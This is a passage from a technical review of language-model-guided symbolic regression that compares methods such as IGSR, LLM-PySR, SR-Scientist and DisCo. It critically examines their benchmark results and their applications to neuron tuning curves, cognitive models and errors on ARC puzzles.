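The squared term has a negative influence because the equation predicts better without it. Multiplied out, the formula for the influence is Δⱼ = wⱼ² × (the average of ψⱼ²) + 2wⱼ × (the average of rᵢψⱼ(xᵢ)). The first part can't be negative, so the influence is negative only if the term pushes predictions the wrong way on data the regression hasn't seen.

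IGSR keeps the six terms with the highest influence, refits their weights, and lists the kept and dropped terms in the next prompt. Measuring influence with the other weights held fixed is quick but can be misleading. If the regression splits 2x between two nearly identical terms, removing either one appears to hurt the fit, even though the other could make up for it after refitting. Saveliev and colleagues tested the rule on data with many such near-duplicate terms and report that it still kept every real signal.

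The system uses Monte Carlo tree search to explore several lines of revision at once. Each node of the tree is an equation, and its branches are revisions of that equation. The search favours equations with low validation error but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried, so that it doesn't use all 30 expansions on one early success.

The evidence for the influence scores and the tree search comes from simulated lung tumours under chemotherapy and radiotherapy, with 25 runs per version. The full system had an average normalized error of 0.0008. The error was 0.29 ± 0.64 without the influence scores, 0.63 ± 1.35 without the tree search, and 4.85 ± 2.36 without either (95% confidence intervals). Only the version without either is clearly worse than the full system, because the other two intervals are so wide that a few failed runs could account for the difference. When the researchers removed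 the influence scores, they also had a language model choose the terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores.

Since the tumour data come from a known formula, Saveliev and colleagues could check whether IGSR found the correct terms as well as how closely its equations fit the data. In 12 of the 25 runs, IGSR found the same six terms of the formula. The other 13 runs replaced x·log x, which describes how tumour growth slows, with combinations of √x and log x. No run found the formula's seventh term, whose effect was very small at the simulated doses.

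They also applied IGSR to real data on RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies genes into RNA and often pauses along the way. In the equation for pause strength, DNA methylation (chemical marks on the DNA) had a negative overall effect, which suggested that it suppresses pausing. To test this, they treated human cancer cells with a drug that removes methylation. The pauses became more frequent and stronger in two separate repeats. The drug also has other effects on cells, so the result supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it. It is still stronger evidence than another good fit, because the experiment could have contradicted the hypothesis.

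### Code that examines the data first

A scientist with a new dataset usually plots it before guessing a formula. For example, if we plot the planets' orbital periods T against their distances from the Sun R, the curve is hard to identify by eye. But plotting log T against log R gives a straight line with a slope of 3/2, so T² is proportional to R³, which is Kepler's third law.

*Programmatic Context Augmentation for LLM-based Symbolic Regression* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a data-analysis step to LLM-SR. In each iteration of the new system, ProAug, the language model first writes code to analyse the data. ProAug runs the code and adds the results, such as averages and correlations between transformed variables, to the prompt used to generate equations.

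The researchers first tested the idea with a fixed set of statistics on a single problem, whose true formula multiplies two variables and divides by two others. They hid the variables' names and meanings from the model. The model did not get close in 100 steps when the prompt contained only the task, or when it also contained 12 sample points. When the researchers added the statistics, the model used the strong correlation between log y and the logarithms of the inputs to propose y = x₀ᵃ·x₁ᵇ·x₂ᶜ·x₃ᵈ. After the optimizer fitted the exponents, the error was around 10⁻¹³. This shows how useful a good statistic can be, although the researchers had chosen statistics that suit a formula made of products and powers.

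The wider test covered 33 problems, with 150 iterations each. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as proposer, ProAug cut the average error on 17 rearranged physics formulas from 0.230 to 0.067. On 16 synthetic problems, it cut the average from 0.071 to 0.036, while the fixed statistics raised it to 0.288. Liu and colleagues write that ProAug with DeepSeek improved results on all tasks, but in their table the error in biology rose from 0.060 to 0.094. That average covers only three problems, so one bad run can change it substantially. ProAug also makes an extra model request in every iteration, so a comparison using the same number of requests would be less favourable to it.

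Another change addresses overfitting during the search. Liu and colleagues noticed that LLM-SR's score on the fitted data did not always predict its performance on new data, so they split the training data, fitted the constants on one part and scored the equation on the other.

### Training the proposer on equations

All these systems use language models that learned about formulas from general text. In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to read a table of numbers and write the formula behind it. They generated 160,000 random formulas, computed data points for each, and randomly labelled the variables with physical quantities, such as mass or voltage, that made the units on both sides match.

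In the first stage of training, the model learns to reproduce the correct formula for each table. In the second, it writes eight formulas per table, and reinforcement learning makes the better ones more likely. A formula gets no reward if it is not valid mathematics or its units don't match. Otherwise, its reward depends on how well it fits the data, how much of its structure is correct, and whether its whole form matches the correct formula.

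On new formulas from the same generator, the untrained Qwen3-8B explained 2% of the variance. Yao and colleagues raised this to 75.8% with the first stage of training and 76.3% with the second, still below PySR's 86.5%. SymbolicLM beat PySR, reaching 90.6%, only after they added a search loop in which the model revises its best formulas and BFGS fits the constants.

LLM-SR reached 67.7% with the same untrained model, but Yao and colleagues let it sample only 32 equations per problem, far fewer than it normally does. On physics formulas outside the training set, SymbolicLM and PySR explained nearly the same amount of variance, but SymbolicLM's predictions all fell within a set tolerance somewhat more often.

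Training with the physical labels made almost no difference. The share of formulas within that tolerance rose from 43.0% to 43.8%, and the fit became slightly worse. This is probably because the labels were random. Apart from its units, the word "voltage" carried no information about which formula to expect, whereas in real physics it would.

### When the optimizer misses a good skeleton

In each of these loops, a skeleton can score poorly because its form is wrong, or because its form is right but the optimizer failed to find its constants. Yao and colleagues point out that the language model can't distinguish these cases from the error alone.

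A correct skeleton can score badly if its constants are fitted poorly. For example, the skeleton sin(bx) fits data from y = sin(5x), measured between x = 0 and x = 10, with zero error if b = 5. But plotted against b, the error has one deep, narrow valley around 5 and only shallow ripples elsewhere. A method that only moves downhill reaches the bottom of the valley if it starts between about 4.6 and 5.4. If it starts at b = 1, it stops in a nearby ripple, where the normalized error is about 1.9. The skeleton then scores worse than a constant, and LLM-SR would discard it. Discarded equations never appear in later prompts, so those prompts wouldn't show the proposer that it was close.

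Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, measured how often good candidates are lost in this way. They built a more thorough fitting procedure, SAGE-Fit, which works in three steps:

1. It separates the constants that linear regression can solve exactly from the rest. In a·sin(bx + c) + d, the best a and d follow directly once b and c are known, so only two constants remain to search for.
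2. It draws 100 random settings of the remaining constants and picks eight whose predictions differ most from one another. Settings that look different may describe the same curve, as sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) do, so random starts often repeat the same attempt.
3. It runs a downhill search from each of the eight and keeps the best result.

SAGE-Fit refitted the equations that LLM-SR had discarded in its searches on 129 synthetic problems, with a small Qwen model as proposer. On average, 22% of the discarded equations fitted better than the equation LLM-SR had preferred at the time, once both had been refitted. The share was 48% for problems in materials science and 6% for those in physics, and it reached 66% in the worst run.

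In a second test, Wang and colleagues collected 200 equations that had improved the score during real searches, and fitted each one with four procedures, starting from the same values. They counted a fit as a miss if its error was more than three times the lowest of the four.

| Procedure | Missed | Median time per equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BFGS, one start | 70% | 0.16 s |
| BFGS, several starts | 54.5% | 0.37 s |
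| SAGE-Fit with random starts | 15% | 0.96 s |
| SAGE-Fit | 9.5% | 0.57 s |

Using several random starts, as ICSR does, helped only a little. Most of the gain came from solving the linear constants exactly. IGSR avoids much of the problem because, in its standard form, the regression only has to find linear weights. But the language model must then choose any constant inside a term, such as the 5 in sin(5x), without help from an optimizer.

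These figures count better fits, but a more careful optimizer can also improve the fit of a wrong but flexible skeleton. Some of the 22% must be of this kind. A fairer test is whether the search ends with the correct form more often. Wang and colleagues added SAGE-Fit to LLM-SR and gave the original and modified versions half an hour per problem. They also refitted the original version's final equations with SAGE-Fit, so that any remaining difference had to come from the search. The modified version found the correct form for 16 of 129 problems, compared with 10 for the original. In physics, where few good candidates had been lost, the modified version still left 39 of 44 problems unsolved.

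## Which part of the search should the language model do?

Most of the systems described so far use the language model to write equations. Someone or something must also decide where to search and which results to keep, and the model could make those decisions instead. Take the Langmuir equation for gas sticking to a surface, q = c₁p/(c₂ + p). A language model could help to find it in any of four roles:

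- An author writes the skeleton c₁p/(c₂ + p), and an optimizer fits the constants.
- A controller chooses the settings for a numerical program such as PySR. It might select p as the only variable, allow addition, multiplication and division, and limit the formula's size. PySR then finds the formula.
- A judge reads the formulas that a program has found, along with their errors, and decides which to keep.
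- An agent runs the whole inquiry, deciding at each step whether to analyse the data, try an equation or stop.

A result means something different when the language model judges the formulas, because the model, unlike a numerical scorer, may rate familiar-looking formulas more highly.

### Author, judge and controller on the same equations

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, compared the first three roles using GPT-5.1. They argue that a language model should choose where to search and leave the rest to numerical software. Their controller, LLM-PySR, runs for up to ten rounds:

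1. GPT-5.1 reads a description of the problem, statistics on the data and notes from earlier rounds. It picks up to five input variables, a set of operators and a maximum depth for the formula. It can also define up to three new variables, such as the ratio of two old ones.
2. Ordinary code removes invalid choices, and PySR searches within the remaining settings.
3. GPT-5.1 comments on the results, but numerical rules decide which formulas count as successes.
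4. GPT-5.1 notes which variables and operators worked, for use in the next round.

In the judge version, GPT-5.1's verdicts replace the numerical rules. GPT-5.1 writes the skeletons itself in the author version, without PySR. Xie and colleagues also ran PySR alone, LLM-SR, and DrSR, which is similar to LLM-SR. They used 74 of the 100 physics equations from the AI Feynman test set.

| Role | Share of points within 10% | NMSE | Tokens per equation |
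| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controller (LLM-PySR) | 0.958 ± 0.165 | 0.034 ± 0.023 | 91,000 |
| Judge | 0.952 ± 0.183 | 0.030 ± 0.135 | 103,000 |
| PySR alone | 0.922 ± 0.237 | 0.104 ± 0.170 | none |
| Author | 0.892 ± 0.259 | 0.387 ± 2.050 | 450,000 |
| LLM-SR | 0.892 ± 0.270 | 0.051 ± 0.028 | 2,208,000 |
| DrSR | 0.665 ± 0.385 | 0.169 ± 0.068 | 2,835,000 |

The first column of results is the average share of test points that a formula predicts to within 10%. It doesn't show whether the formula is correct. For relativistic mass, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), DrSR returned a straight line with an NMSE of 0.42. The line still scored 0.993, because the mass changes little over most of the range tested. On the same equation, the controller scored 1 with a long expression of the wrong form.

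The figures after ± are standard deviations across the 74 equations, so they don't show the lower variance between runs that Xie and colleagues cite as evidence that the controller is more stable than the judge. The controller's lead over PySR is 0.036, equivalent to two or three of the 74 equations going from complete failure to complete success. The standard error of that lead is about 0.034 if we treat the scores as independent samples. The controller's lead over the judge is equivalent to less than half an equation, and the judge has the slightly lower NMSE. Its lead over the author and LLM-SR is a little under two standard errors. Only DrSR is clearly worse, and Xie and colleagues limited it to 40 formulas per equation.

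The computing budgets were also unequal, since PySR alone had one run of 200 iterations while the controller could start up to ten runs of 100 to 500 iterations each. Some or all of the controller's lead may come from the extra runs, which PySR could have made without a language model. The author was limited in a different way, because its optimizer tried only two starting points for the constants, all ones and all zeros. Wang and colleagues found that such limited fitting misses many good equations.

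The reduction in tokens is much clearer, since LLM-SR used 24 times as many as the controller. But token counts don't include the processor time PySR needs.

The test was also a poor measure of scientific knowledge, because some of the data seem to have the wrong labels, which would mislead a model that relied on them. In the relativistic mass problem, only one input varies, and it is labelled m₀. LLM-SR fitted the data exactly with m₀/√|1 − m₀²|. That formula is right only if the column contains the speed of light c, with the mass and velocity both fixed at 1. The exact solution for kinetic energy likewise treats a column labelled as mass as a velocity.

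### What a controller can rule out

A controller helps by making the search smaller. The full list in LLM-PySR has 23 operators, so there are about 148 million ways to fill six operator positions in a formula. If the controller keeps only six of the operators, there are about 47,000. But if it removes something the true formula needs, PySR may never find that formula, however long it runs. Xie and colleagues call this loss pruning bias, and include it in an upper limit on how much worse the chosen formula is than the best possible one:

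excess error ≲ B + √((C + Λ + log(1/δ))/n) + η

Here B is the pruning bias, the extra error of the best formula that remains. C measures the complexity of the remaining set of formulas, Λ is the penalty for having used the data to choose that set, n is the number of data points, δ is the chance that the limit fails, and η is the error from ending the search early. PySR alone has no pruning bias but a larger C. An author has a small C but probably a large B, because the search can only reach skeletons the author writes. A judge adds another term for picking the wrong candidate. A role with a lower limit can still do worse in practice, so the inequality doesn't determine which role is best.

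One of the 74 equations illustrates pruning bias. The true formula is x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + x₃y₃, with y₃ fixed at 1. The controller created two new variables, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and y₁ + y₂, and its final formula uses only these. No such formula can be correct, because swapping y₁ and y₂ changes the true value but not the sums. The controller's formula still scored 0.81, compared with 0.15 for PySR alone, so narrowing the search helped. LLM-SR found the exact formula, perhaps because the variable names suggest a dot product.

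Xie and colleagues also used LLM-PySR to predict how many charging cycles a lithium-ion battery will last. It returned

log₁₀(cycles) = 3.208 − 9.535d + 4.475·|0.0411 − d|

where d is the largest downward shift in the battery's discharge curve between cycles 10 and 100. On 40 batteries kept out of the search, the formula explained 83% of the variance in log lifetime, with a typical error of about 20% in the number of cycles. Plotted against d, it consists of two straight lines that meet at 0.0411, which Xie and colleagues interpret as the boundary between mild and severe early degradation. Log lifetime falls almost three times as steeply below that point as above it. The researchers had already calculated 11 measures from the battery data, so the controller had to recognise a useful variable but didn't have to invent it.

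### Agents that run the whole search

In *SR-Scientist* (Xia, Sun and Liu, 2025), the language model decides what to do next at every step, whereas a controller makes its choices at a fixed point in each round. It has one tool that runs any code it writes to analyse the data, and another that fits the constants in a skeleton and returns the error. For example, it might fit an equation, look for a pattern in the remaining errors, and add a term to account for it. After at most 25 steps, it starts again with a list of its best equations. It can do this 40 times, for a total of up to 1,000 model requests.

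Xia and colleagues tested the agent on the 129 synthetic problems in LLM-SRBench, whose equations combine known scientific terms with invented ones. They discarded the worst 5% of predictions for each problem and counted it as solved if the rest were all within 1% of the true values. PySR solved 29.5% of the problems. The agent solved between 32.3% and 63.6%, depending on which of five open models it used, and beat LLM-SR with all five. It did best with GPT-OSS-120B, although LLM-SR solved 28.2% with that model, its fourth-best result. With the weakest model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the agent barely beat PySR until Xia and colleagues trained the model on similar problems, which raised the result to 40.9%.

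KeplerAgent, a physics-guided agent by Yang and colleagues, combines the agent and controller roles. It chooses its own steps but leaves the final equation to PySR or to PySINDy, which selects terms from a list. It can give PySR a template such as f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₃) if the effect of x₃ seems separate from the rest. Another tool looks for symmetries. Suppose two quantities change according to dx/dt = ax + by and dy/dt = cx + ey. If the system behaves the same way after any rotation, e must equal a and c must equal −b, leaving two constants to find instead of four. Assuming a symmetry that the system lacks would exclude the true equation, which is another example of pruning bias.

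Yang and colleagues tested KeplerAgent with GPT-4o-mini on 10 systems of two differential equations each. It found the correct form of 15 of the 20 equations, compared with 8 for PySR and 6 for LLM-SR. With noisy data, the counts were 9, 3 and 2. The test favoured the agent because the researchers chose problems in which physical structure narrows the search, and because the other two methods had to find each equation separately.

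One run of KeplerAgent found the correct form for 39 of 111 rearranged physics equations, while PySR found 42. KeplerAgent took about four minutes per equation, and PySR took about 40. Taking the best of three runs raised KeplerAgent's count to 47, but the researchers chose the best run by its error on the test data and gave PySR only one run.

A search can also divide the model's work into several roles. *A-SR* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model with four sets of instructions. The generator proposes new structures, the analyst looks for missing terms, the simplifier shortens formulas, and the reviewer checks for errors. Ordinary code chooses the next role. For example, if many recent formulas have failed to run, it favours the reviewer and includes those failures in the prompt. It also keeps a score for each role, which rises when that role's formulas are valid or beat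 the best so far.

With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, this system solved an average of 48.3% of the problems across the four fields of LLM-SRBench's synthetic set, compared with about 24% for LLM-SR. This may overstate its advantage, because Zhao and colleagues average its results on training data with those on validation data. On measurements of how aluminium stretches under load, it did about as well as LLM-SR, with an NMSE of 0.020 against 0.021 in the fitted range and 0.054 against 0.052 outside it.

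### Why the studies disagree

Xie and colleagues found that language models that write equations did slightly worse than PySR, but *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, from December 2025, found that they did much better. That paper tested four models in LLM-SR's loop, with up to 1,000 iterations, on simulated nonlinear systems such as oscillators. A problem counted as solved only if the equation's predictions were within 10% at every test point. PySR, with default settings, solved 13.8% of problems within the fitted range and 3.4% outside it, while GPT-5 solved 55.2% and 51.7%.

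| Study and problems | Measure | PySR | Model as author | Model as controller or agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xie and colleagues, 74 textbook equations | points within 10% | 92% | 89% | 96% |
| Xia and colleagues, 129 new equations | problems solved to within 1% | 29% | 25–41% | 32–64% |
| Yang and colleagues, 111 rearranged equations | correct form | 38% | 32% | 35%, or 42% for best of three |
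| Yang and colleagues, 20 differential equations | correct form | 40% | 30% | 75% |
| *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, nonlinear systems | problems solved to within 10%, fitted range | 14% | 48–59% | not tested |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of score. PySR scores formulas on both error and length, while LLM-SR scores them only on error. On the rearranged equations, PySR found the correct form more often, but its average NMSE was higher, at 0.28 against LLM-SR's 0.009. Yang and colleagues suggest that when LLM-SR can't find the true formula, it returns a complicated one that fits. The December evaluation scored only the fit, which favours such formulas. For one oscillator, DeepSeek-R1 wrote nine terms with ten constants, while PySR's formula had four constants. Extra terms can increase the error outside the fitted range, where DeepSeek-R1's average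 NMSE was 1,009 and PySR's was 476. Both are far worse than guessing the average, probably because a few formulas had extremely large errors.

In these studies, methods that use a language model did best against PySR on new equations, even though the textbook equations were in the model's training data. One reason is that many of the textbook problems were easy. With most inputs fixed, Coulomb's law became a constant times one variable, which every method found. The new equations are longer, but many of their terms are standard, such as damping terms, and a language model can produce these from its training. PySR has to build each term from single operators, and every additional variable makes this harder.

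Xie and colleagues also tested methods on seven harder problems. Those in which the language model writes the equations did well on standard forms and failed on unusual ones, including bacterial growth. That conflicts with the original LLM-SR results, in which LLM-SR was the only method to do well on bacterial growth. The two studies used different scores and different language models, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

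The computing budget matters too. PySR did best relative to authors and agents on the rearranged equations, where it ran for 40 minutes per problem. Xia and colleagues stopped it after 100,000 formulas, which is 100 times as many as they allowed the language-model methods, but few for a program that relies on testing many candidates that each take little computing.

The strength of the model probably matters most for agents, which make the most decisions. GPT-OSS-120B solved more than twice as many problems when it worked as an agent as when it worked as an author, whereas KeplerAgent, which leaves the equations to numerical software, did well on differential equations with the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. These results suggest using a weak model to set up a numerical search and giving a strong model more freedom. None of these studies compared a controller with an unrestricted agent on the same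 problems using the same model, and the newest model they used was GPT-5.1.

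## What have these searches found in brains, behaviour and AI systems?

In most of the tests so far, the true equation was known. Nobody knows the true equation for a brain, a person's choices or a language model, so a formula for one of these needs a different test that it could fail, such as predicting a measurement that the scorer never used.

### A tuning curve with a sharp peak

Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see, respond most strongly to stripes at one angle. A neuron's tuning curve shows how its response falls as the stripes turn away from that angle. The standard equation for this curve is a Gaussian, or bell curve, exp(−θ²), where θ is the distance from the preferred angle in units of the curve's width.

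Bell curves fit the responses of single neurons in mice fairly well, but they wrongly predict the joint activity of many neurons. To describe a population, researchers compute its principal components, which are patterns of joint activity ranked by how much of the variance each explains. If every neuron had a bell-shaped curve, the variance would fall at least exponentially from one component to the next, and a few components would explain almost all the variance. In recordings from mice that watched drifting stripes, the variance of the nth component falls only as n⁻⁴. Neuroscientists call such a population code high-dimensional because many components contribute.

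A lab at University College London used a language model to search for a better tuning equation and published the result in a 2025 preprint, *Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery*. The search worked much like FunSearch. The model wrote programs that predicted a neuron's response, and a scorer compared the predictions with recordings of single neurons. The prompts also included images of plots showing where earlier attempts missed the real tuning curves. The lab reports in The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* that the system ran for 45 minutes, tested a few hundred candidates and cost $8.25 in tokens.

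The best equation made several small changes to the Gaussian. The important one was to replace the exponent 2 with a free parameter p:

response ∝ exp(−|θ|ᵖ)

This function is common in other sciences, where it is called the "stretched exponential". With p = 2 it is the Gaussian. With p = 1 the two sides meet in a corner, and below 1 the peak becomes a spike. Between 1 and 2 the peak looks round but isn't mathematically smooth, because its curvature is infinite at the top. The lab's 2026 conference abstract, *AI-discovered tuning equations explain high-dimensional population codes*, reports that most fitted values of p are near 1.

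The shape of the tuning curve's peak matters because it affects how quickly the variance falls with frequency. If all the neurons have the same tuning curve and their preferred angles are spread evenly, the principal components are sine and cosine waves, and the variance at frequency k is proportional to the square of how much of that frequency the curve contains. A smooth curve contains very little of the high frequencies. A curve with a corner contains more of them, in amounts that fall only as k⁻², so the variance falls as k⁻⁴. With a width of 1, the variance at frequency 10, relative to frequency 0, is about one ten-thousandth for exp(−|θ|) and about 2 × 10⁻²² for the Gaussian.

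For other values of p below 2, the same reasoning gives a variance that falls as k to the power −2(p + 1). If p had been 0.5 in the single neurons, the population's variance should have fallen as n⁻³, and if it had been 1.5, as n⁻⁵. A value near 1 predicts the n⁻⁴ seen in the recordings.

The scorer used only single neurons, so the new equation's match with the population is much better evidence for it than a good fit to single neurons would be. It fit single neurons only modestly better than the Gaussian, because the two curves differ only near the peak. A researcher who looked only at that score might have kept the Gaussian. The new equation also fit head-direction cells better than the classical equations did. These are neurons in another part of the brain that respond when an animal faces a certain way.

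People did a large part of the work. They chose the problem, the data and the scoring rule, and they recognised what the winning equation meant. They also proved that a high-dimensional code for a stimulus like this one requires peaks that aren't smooth. In simulations, they showed that a weighted sum of the responses could tell apart two very similar angles with such a code, but not with smooth curves, however large the weights. The researchers, who decided which results to pursue, already knew that smooth curves were the obstacle, but they didn't tell the language model. The Transmitter piece describes the equation as obvious in retrospect, and members of the lab wondered why none of them had thought of it.

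The match with n⁻⁴ calls for caution, partly because a population's spectrum may not follow a single power law. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) cites Pospisil and Pillow's reanalysis of recordings from the mouse visual cortex, in which a broken power law, with different exponents over different ranges, fitted better than a single one. Those recordings are best known for a different slope, roughly n⁻¹, in response to natural images. If the spectrum for stripes also follows a broken power law, it matches n⁻⁴ over only part of its range.

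### Programs that predict choices

In a typical learning experiment, a person or an animal chooses again and again between options that pay off with different probabilities. A cognitive model is a program that predicts each choice from the earlier choices and rewards. The standard model keeps a value Q for each option and updates it after each reward r:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets how far one outcome moves the value. With α = 0.3, a reward of 1 raises a value of 0.5 to 0.65. The model then assigns higher choice probabilities to options with higher values.

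Castro and colleagues adapted FunSearch to this problem in 2025. In their system, CogFunSearch, the language model writes the update rule as a program, and an optimizer fits constants such as α separately for each individual. The score is the likelihood of the individual's choices under the fitted program. For each species studied (people, rats and fruit flies), the search found programs that predicted choices better than the best models researchers had written by hand.

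A program can earn a high likelihood in ways that have nothing to do with a mind. For example, it might read the choice it is supposed to predict. Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, therefore added tests of plausibility to the loop. Their system, DisCo, rejects any program that fails one of four checks:

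1. The same inputs must always give the same prediction.
2. The program must compute its prediction without using the choice being predicted.
3. Scrambling later trials must leave earlier predictions unchanged.
4. The program may not use negative positions in a list, which in Python count back from the end and so could reveal later data.

A second component, the Cleaner, looks for constants that rise and fall together across participants or hardly vary between them. It then prompts the language model to simplify the program and keeps the shorter version if the score stays about the same.

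Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on a planning task, a learning task in which the best option keeps changing, and a memory task in which people judge whether they have seen a word before. The proposer was Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open model, and each run tested 200 programs. The score was the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k·log n − 2·log L

where k is the number of constants, n the number of trials and L the likelihood. Lower is better. The table gives the average per participant, for people whose data the search had not used. The constants came from the first half of each person's trials, and the score from the second half.

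| Task | Established model | DisCo, starting from that model | DisCo, starting from a minimal model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 255.2 | 221.3 | 240.5 |
| Learning | 76.1 | 74.5 | 70.6 |
| Memory | 61.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 |

DisCo beat the established model on all three tasks. Starting from existing theory helped on the planning task, but the search did better without it on the other two.

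The learning result suggests a different explanation of why people differ. The established model gives each person two learning rates, one for better-than-expected outcomes and one for worse-than-expected outcomes. The discovered program has a single learning rate and lets the values of unchosen options decay, as if people forgot them. If forgetting is the cause, then when the best option changes, people should take longer to switch to the new one if they haven't chosen it for a long time. An experiment in which the delay made no difference would count against the program, even if the program had a good BIC.

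The plausibility checks made the scores worse. On the planning task, starting from a simpler model, the average BIC (lower is better) was 221 with both components and 158 with neither. Without them, almost 18% of the accepted programs gave different outputs for the same input, and 2.5% used the choice they were supposed to predict. The standard deviation between runs rose from 2 to 66. Selecting a system by average BIC alone would therefore have favoured the version that accepted these invalid programs.

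Kwon and colleagues also tested whether the fitted constants were related to anything outside the task. In three example runs with the checks, the constant that measures how much a person plans ahead was lower in older participants (correlations of −0.19 to −0.23) and higher in those with higher IQ (0.12 to 0.19), as earlier studies had found. In one run without the checks, the BIC fell to 173, but both correlations disappeared, and another constant's correlation with IQ changed from positive to negative. The correlations are small and the runs are only examples, so this is supporting evidence at most.

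The comparison with GeCCo, an earlier system that also uses a language model to write cognitive models, is harder to interpret. Two of GeCCo's five final programs on each task failed the validity checks, partly because GeCCo lets the language model edit the code that computes the likelihood. In some programs the probabilities of the options didn't add up to 1. On the memory task, the valid GeCCo programs had an average BIC of 838, against 56 for DisCo. Random guessing on about 50 yes-or-no trials would score about 69, so the GeCCo programs did far worse than guessing. GeCCo fits all of a person's trials at once, and the researchers suggest that it did worse here because they fitted its constants on half the trials and tested them on the rest. That mismatch probably explains more of the gap than any difference in quality between the two searches.

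*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes AutoCog, a system that develops theories of how people make decisions and tests them in new experiments. Language-model agents argue for competing theories, each written as a program, and design experiments for which the theories make different predictions. AutoCog runs these experiments on human participants and writes a new theory from the results. One of its findings was that people's choices show diminishing sensitivity to the value of a cue, so each further increase in the value affects the choice less than the one before. The researchers preregistered this prediction before collecting data from new participants, who behaved as predicted.

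Diminishing sensitivity is an old idea in research on money and risk, and the stretched exponential was already known in other sciences. In both cases, the search found the form in an area where specialists had not been using it.

### Rules behind wrong answers

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for a program to explain each wrong answer to the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, whereas cognitive models usually describe what many choices have in common. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

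In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most frequent wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red. That works for the first two examples but fails on the third, so the people who gave this answer may have noticed a real pattern and stopped checking too soon.

LeGris and colleagues call their method Behavior-Conditioned Symbolic Synthesis, or BCSS. It starts from a reference program that solves the puzzle correctly, written in a small language with 160 operations on grids, such as rotating or recolouring. For each wrong answer, the procedure is:

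1. A Gemini model receives the puzzle, the reference program and the wrong answer, and suggests changes to the program that would produce that answer. It makes 15 attempts, five each with a limit of two, four and eight changed lines.
2. Ordinary code makes the changes and deletes any lines that no longer affect the output.
3. The computer runs each program and keeps it only if it reproduces the wrong answer. For grids of ten or more cells, up to two cells may differ.

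The answers came from an existing dataset of more than 1,700 people. The researchers removed answers that were probably slips, such as copies of the input or grids with only one or two wrong cells, which left 7,402 wrong answers. BCSS reproduced 3,636 of them, or 49.1%. It found a median of two different programs for each wrong answer it reproduced, so the method often can't identify which rule a person used.

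To find out what the language model added, LeGris and colleagues also tried every possible one-line change to the reference programs for half of the puzzles. This gave 16.7 million programs and took about 16 hours on 52 processor cores. It reproduced 25.8% of the wrong attempts, while BCSS reproduced 52.5% of the attempts on the same puzzles. BCSS also found 89% of the matching programs from the exhaustive search. Most of its advantage probably comes from changing several lines at once, which would take too much computation in an exhaustive search. In this task the language model mainly allows a deeper search, and the check on each program is just as strict.

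BCSS assumes that people's wrong answers tend to lie close to the right rule. That assumption would have failed if the search had reproduced very few of those answers. The search reproduced 49.1%, but this figure is hard to judge without knowing how many arbitrary grids the method could reproduce, since the language model is given the answer and may change up to eight lines. A good comparison would be wrong grids that nobody produced by following a rule. If BCSS also reproduced nearly half of those, its success with human answers would be little evidence for the assumption.

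BCSS only replaces lines and then deletes those that have become useless, so its programs can get shorter but never longer. To control for this, LeGris and colleagues ran the same procedure with the correct answer in place of the wrong one. On the puzzles with reference programs written by people, the programs for human errors were 19.1% shorter than the reference, compared with 5.2% in the control. On the other puzzles, where Gemini had also written the reference programs, the figures were 24.3% and 2.7%. They conclude that people often settle on a rule simpler than the right one.

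The control probably doesn't remove the whole bias. The reference program already produces the correct answer, so only a wrong answer requires changing what the program computes, and replacing a single line can make many others unnecessary. In one puzzle, replacing a search over eight rotations and reflections with a fixed rotation removed 14 lines. Random changes that produce wrong grids would be a fairer control, because they would show how much programs shrink when the answer has to change.

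The programs can also be run on the examples that the participants saw. About 21% of the reproduced attempts matched programs that solve some of the examples, and 1.7% matched programs that solve all of them, so these programs are arguably as valid as the intended rule. Programs that solve only some of the examples solved the first more often than the last (41% versus 17% on the first set of puzzles). This could be because people form a rule early and stop checking it, but LeGris and colleagues acknowledge that it could also be because the puzzles' designers tend to put the simplest examples first.

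For more than three quarters of the reproduced attempts, however, the matching program solves none of the examples. If those programs were the rules people had in mind, then most people chose a rule that failed every example on the screen. Some may have been careless, and a program has to match an example exactly to count as solving it. Many of the programs may also give the same answer as the person for a different reason. When the researchers created wrong answers by changing programs in known ways, BCSS reproduced nearly all of them but recovered the exact program used in only about two thirds of cases.

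The same method works on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. LeGris and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, which has settings for how much reasoning it does. The last column shows, in percentage points, how much shorter the error programs were than the control programs on puzzles where people and every model made mistakes.

| Model and setting | Puzzles solved | Errors reproduced | Extra shortening |
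| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 51.5% | 11.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54.4% | 18.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59.3% | 23.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 62.8% | 29.3 |

People solved about 60% on a single attempt. With less reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B made errors that matched simpler programs. This comparison within one model is more convincing than the link between accuracy and simplicity across models and people, which is based on five data points, one of them the human average.

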